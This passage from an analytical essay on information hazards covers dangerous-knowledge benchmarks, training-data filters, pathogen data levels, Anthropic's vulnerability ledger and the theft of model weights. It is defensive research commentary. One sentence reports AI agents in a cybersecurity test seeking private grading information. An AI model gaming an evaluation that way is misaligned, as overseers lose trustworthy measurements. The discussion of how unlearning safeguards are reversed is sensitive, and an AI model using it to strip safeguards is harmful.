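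A pause leaves less to steal, but it also leaves defenders unaware of weaknesses that others may find. Mowshowitz guesses that Chinese developers could make the same discoveries in about 12 months, and quotes an investor who expects 6 to 9. Mowshowitz still thinks a pause could be right if the consequences of a discovery were bad enough. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

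### The charge of marketing

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear when it restricted Mythos, although critics had accused OpenAI of much the same over GPT-2. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a broader version of the charge in a *New York Times* essay, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*.

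The essay is about 30 November, when rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. Anthropic said nothing until it published its theoretical paper that evening. In the meantime its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more regulation of advanced AI, and the company's share price jumped. Critics suspect that large AI companies want rules that only they can afford to follow.

The companies reply that early warnings give defenders time to prepare, and that trying to break encryption is ordinary good practice, since people trust an encryption method only after many attempts to break it have failed. Anthropic also gave up some revenue by restricting Mythos, though it gained publicity and close relationships with large customers.

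A company's motive for announcing a danger matters less when outsiders can check the claim. In 2019 OpenAI warned of misuse that nobody had yet seen. With Mythos, software makers could confirm that the reported flaws were real, and in December British officials confirmed the cryptographic discovery. Even when a claim is true, marketing can make an attention hazard worse, because a company that wants publicity has a reason to describe the danger more vividly and more often than defenders need.

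### How to tell whether an announcement helped rivals or attackers

Outsiders can't tell whether news of Anthropic's discovery sped up OpenAI's, because the companies are withholding the exact dates. According to the *New York Times* report, Anthropic knew of the elliptic-curve weakness by October and OpenAI reproduced it in November. In their joint statement, the companies say they found weaknesses "separately". If OpenAI's researchers had heard nothing of Anthropic's discovery, the weakness was probably within reach of any laboratory with a good enough model, and a public announcement would give such a rival less help.

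AI companies could also examine the requests their models receive. If an announcement attracts attackers, requests for help with breaking elliptic curves should have risen more after 2 December than requests about comparable mathematics. The library study of banned books made the same kind of comparison. Many of the new requests would come from curious people or defenders, so analysts would have to examine the users who kept asking. Both companies say they are strengthening safeguards against such requests, which should make the requests easier to count.

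Researchers could measure the effect on rivals by comparing how quickly they matched results that a company announced but withheld with how quickly they matched similar results that a company kept quiet. A shorter delay after announcements would suggest that the announcements helped rivals. But companies tend to announce their most impressive results, which rivals would pursue anyway, and rapid progress in AI shortens every delay.

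Evidence about how states respond to an announcement will be the hardest to get. A captured document or a defector might reveal that an announcement prompted a programme, as al-Zawahiri's memo did for al-Qaeda. A government that learned to read other countries' messages would try to hide it, so a lack of known attacks on elliptic curves would be only weak evidence that the announcement did no harm.

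## Collections of dangerous knowledge in AI

A company that withholds a dangerous AI model or result still has to store it somewhere. People who work on AI safety also collect dangerous material on purpose, because their methods require examples. To test a model for knowledge of how to make weapons, they have to write questions about weapons, and to train a filter that removes dangerous documents, they have to gather some of those documents first. Using AI to look for software flaws leaves them with a record of unrepaired flaws. A trained model is also a collection, because it retains much of what was in its training data.

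### Tests of dangerous knowledge

In early 2024 most tests of what AI models knew about weapons were private, so outside researchers couldn't use them to develop safeguards. In response, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step or one component of a weapon. A model that can't answer them probably can't help much with the weapon either.

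Before publication, the team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. The team also had the question set reviewed for compliance with American export controls.

This process removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private set. The team used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy, and two models scored about the same on both sets. The check was useful, but it required keeping a short list of what experts considered too dangerous to print. In the search model, the 1,520 public biology questions are like the broad list and the 122 private ones are like the narrow list. A thief would get only one fact from each answer, and would learn more from the choice of questions, which shows what worries experts.

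The team also collected the biology papers from which it had drawn the questions. The set contains 24,453 papers, all from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Researchers have to register to download it, which gives the team a record of who asked for the papers but no way to take copies back. Studies such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still use the set, so many groups probably have copies by now.

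Some later test-makers have been more cautious. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which covers practical laboratory problems, did not publish its full set of questions. Keeping a test private also stops developers from training a model on the answers, accidentally or deliberately. A thief might find the results more useful than the questions, because the results show which models can help with which problems.

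However, secrecy makes a bad test harder to detect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports giving three language models only the answer choices from WMDP's biology section, without the questions. For 405 of the 1,273 questions, all three models picked the right answer, so a good score on those questions is poor evidence of dangerous knowledge. Outsiders could discover this only because the test was public. Bricman's proposal to publish readable questions with hashed answers would have allowed some outside checks, but not this one, because it needs the answer choices.

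AI agents, as well as human thieves, are a concern. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 looked for private information about how the test was graded.

### Filters that can also collect

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this in two stages:

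1. A language model picked out technical terms from WMDP's biology papers, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passed.
2. A smaller model, trained on examples of dangerous and harmless text, gave each remaining document a score, and the researchers removed those above a threshold.

For their strongest filter they skipped the second stage and removed everything the first stage caught, about 8 percent of the documents.

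The filters worked fairly well. On biology questions that models could not guess from the answer choices, an unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered ones scored 34 to 35 percent, where random guessing would score 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of text the filters had removed. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. It did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

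Someone who wanted dangerous documents could run a filter like this and keep what it removes. Li and colleagues had already used a language model to collect computer-security documents in this way. The model rated passages from 0 to 10 for technical detail about attacks, and they kept only those that scored at least 9.

O'Brien and colleagues published the code for their filter but withheld the documents it had removed. This is only modest protection, because the documents came from a public collection of web pages that anyone with enough computing power could filter again. In this case the risk is small because the filter targets proxy knowledge and is very broad. In a test that included web pages, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the target documents, but fewer than half of the documents it caught were targets. Applied to all 410 million documents in the main training set, it removed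 about 35 million. Even the most lenient version of the two-stage filter removed almost 4 million.

An adversary could not read all 4 million documents, but could start with those the second stage scores highest. The results would be much more useful to the adversary if a company had trained the filter on documents that really were dangerous. Such a company should guard the filter as carefully as those documents.

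Successful filtering also makes the removed documents more valuable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good training text may become the main obstacle for someone trying to restore a model's dangerous knowledge. They also found that filtered models could still use dangerous text when it was given to them directly, for instance through a search tool. A folder of everything the filter had removed could be used either to retrain a model or to supply it with text through such a tool. A developer who only needs a clean training set can delete the removed documents after checking a sample for mistakes.

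### Restricting pathogen data by level

A developer can't filter data out of someone else's model, so some biologists want to restrict the data itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each kind of data would help an AI model learn something dangerous.

| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
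| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or escape detection | Only for people with confirmed identities |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
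| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

Some evidence suggests that this data matters. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when some of the researchers behind the five levels trained it further on the missing kind of data. Developers currently have to guess what to leave out. Jassi Pannu, one of those researchers, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky.

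Under the proposal, scientists would study data at the two highest levels by sending their programs to a locked computing system that holds it, and staff would check the results before releasing them. This is stronger protection than a non-disclosure agreement, because scientists would have no copy of the data to leak. The system could also contain decoys with subtle biological mistakes. Opening one would raise an alarm, since nobody doing legitimate research should need to.

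A locked system holding dangerous data would be worth breaking into. In a memo on the American government's biological data, EBRC (2026) warns that pooling the data without levels of access would give bad actors "a single target". Someone could also combine records that reveal little separately to learn how to reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics. Levels of access reduce this risk for the collection as a whole, but they also put the most dangerous data under one label.

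The definitions could create an attention hazard too. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear public rules that specify virus families, the properties under study and the amount of data, so that institutions treat similar projects alike. An adversary could use the same rules to learn which data is most useful for training a dangerous model. This hazard is probably small as long as the rules describe kinds of experiment rather than particular results. Classifying individual projects could create a greater hazard, because the lead researcher would assign a level before collecting any data. A list of planned level 4 projects would need as much protection as the American government's list of proposals flagged as gain-of-function research.

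The rules would cover only new data, since restricting what is already public would achieve little. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that they might slow the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, but officials would have to recognise the outbreak and act quickly.

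### Anthropic's record of unrepaired flaws

Anthropic's search for software flaws under Project Glasswing has produced a very large collection of unrepaired ones. According to VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings in open-source software by early November 2026 and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. The review counted 217 public findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Most of the other public entries were duplicates or withdrawn. Poireault (2026) covers the review in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

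Most entries in Anthropic's public ledger reveal very little. Until the company notifies the maintainer, an entry shows only a date and a hash of the finding's details, which someone could match only by guessing the details exactly. After notification, the entry also shows a status, but the project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until disclosure, according to the company's description from May, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*.

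An adversary therefore learns from the 4,866 reported findings that open-source software contains many flaws, but not where they are. The totals are only slightly more informative. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) noted that the ledger covered 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects when it opened in May. That is an average of nearly six flaws per project, but an attacker would still have to work out which projects these were.

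Entries could become much more revealing if Anthropic strictly followed its deadlines. Its policy is to share details 90 days after a report or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, but it generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and it allows extensions. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were still hidden after 90 days. If those flaws were still unrepaired, the delay protected users but also took some pressure off the maintainers.

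The count of 217 fixes probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, points out that in September Anthropic's own summary gave 421 patched flaws while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The 45-day wait might explain part of the difference. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the same figures, finds only some of VulnCheck's criticism justified, and notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software.

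A thief would want the private reports rather than the ledger. More than 30,000 findings were not yet public in November, and the collection was growing fast, with nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes since September. Many of the findings may be worthless. The developers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, and in a sample where Anthropic's model had rated 92 percent of flaws as high or critical, maintainers gave only 51 percent that rating. But a thief could use another AI model to sort the findings.

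Some of the flaws would also lose their value before a thief could use them. Maintainers had already patched 18 flaws in the ledger by the time Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people, possibly including attackers, are finding the same ones. Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its existing backlog at its pace so far.

The secrecy has a drawback even if nobody steals anything, because outsiders can't check most of what Anthropic says it has found. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) calls the company's refusal to release details "a big problem".

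### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets by training it, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Most people use a leading model through the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for misuse and block accounts. A thief who copied the weights would avoid these controls. For example, someone with the weights of Anthropic's Mythos could search for software flaws without needing the private reports.

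A thief could also undo most safeguards by training the model further. One such safeguard is unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge. Li and colleagues used it to cut one model's score on their biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to guessing. But when they put another model through unlearning and then trained it on computer-security text, its score on the security questions recovered. They suggest giving the public a model that has been through unlearning and giving approved researchers the original, but someone could still steal the original from the developer. Filtering the training data protects better against theft because the knowledge is missing from every copy.

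In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND define five security levels for protecting model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, the third criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth the most capable states, even when they make theft a top priority. Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, mainly to stop non-state attackers. Among other measures, it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights.

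A limit like this protects model weights because they are very large. Suppose a model takes up a terabyte and no more than one gigabyte an hour can leave without setting off an alarm. Stealing the model unnoticed would take about six weeks. If each of Anthropic's 37,966 findings took up 10 kilobytes, all of them could be stolen in about 23 minutes. A set of 122 test questions would take a few seconds at most. Small collections therefore need other protection, such as encryption and fewer readers.

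Stealing a model's weights usually gives only a short-lived advantage. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 6 to 12 months behind the leading private ones. A thief gains about that much time, which could be enough for a serious attack. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies if someone later discovers that the model is dangerous.

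### Whether AI search weakens attention hazards

Much dangerous material has been safe in practice because nobody noticed it. AI may be ending that protection. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller et al., 2026) reviews a small-scale version of the problem on arXiv, which hosts more than 3 million scientific papers. Authors usually upload their source files, which arXiv makes public, and many forget to delete private comments, passwords or links to unprotected documents. Almost nobody looked at these leftovers until three research teams searched for them automatically. One team scanned every available source file, and another had language models examine 100,000 submissions.

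Pennekamp and colleagues warn that automated discovery can make hard-to-find information searchable. All three teams published only overall figures and did not identify individual papers. The team that scanned everything, which included some of the same researchers, also withheld its analysis code so that others couldn't easily find the exposed papers. Authors can change a leaked password, but they usually can't delete the files. The three studies concern leaked secrets, but a public list of dangerous papers would make those papers easier to find in the same way.

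A list of dangerous papers helps an adversary less if they can find the papers without it. In the search model, 10 of 1,000 papers are useful, and an adversary without a list reads 91 on average to find the first one. Suppose an AI system first reads all 1,000 and picks out 9 of the 10 useful papers, along with some of the 990 harmless ones. The adversary then reads only the papers the system picked.

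| What the adversary reads | Average readings to the first useful paper |
|---|---|
| The whole pile | 91 |
| The AI system's picks, if it wrongly picks 10% of harmless papers | 11 |
| The AI system's picks, if it wrongly picks 1% of harmless papers | 2 |
| The narrow list that experts compiled | 2.3 |

The experts' list saves the adversary about 9 readings instead of 89 with the less accurate system, and none with the more accurate one. No one seems to have measured how accurate current models are at this. When Sharma and colleagues screened biology abstracts with GPT-4.1, the model's scores agreed poorly with its own earlier ones, but GPT-4.1 is old by now, so its results are weak evidence of what adversaries could do today.

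AI search makes a hazard label less revealing only if a careful reader could have learned the same thing from the text. It can't recover an unpublished laboratory result, or an official's private knowledge that a published weapon design is correct, so labels based on such information reveal as much as before. Search also helps only someone who is already interested in the subject. Al-Zawahiri said that warnings had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons, and a faster search would not have helped him before then. But an AI system could now also suggest the subject.

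AI could make other attention hazards worse by combining weak signs that a paper is dangerous. A paper might lack its methods section, have a locked data file, come from a project whose funding was suspended, and appear months later than expected. Suppose each of these signs is three times as common among dangerous papers as among harmless ones, the signs are independent, and 1 percent of papers in the field are dangerous. A paper with one sign has about a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, which is hardly worth following up. A paper with all four has about a 45 percent chance, slightly higher than for a paper on the experts' narrow list.

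An analyst could always have compiled a short list of papers that were flagged or restricted as dangerous, but an AI system could check every paper in a field and update the list each week. An institution that judges each restriction separately may therefore underestimate how much its restrictions reveal together. Companies that host AI models could monitor for users who compile such lists, although many of those users would be librarians, journalists or safety researchers. This monitoring isn't possible when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.
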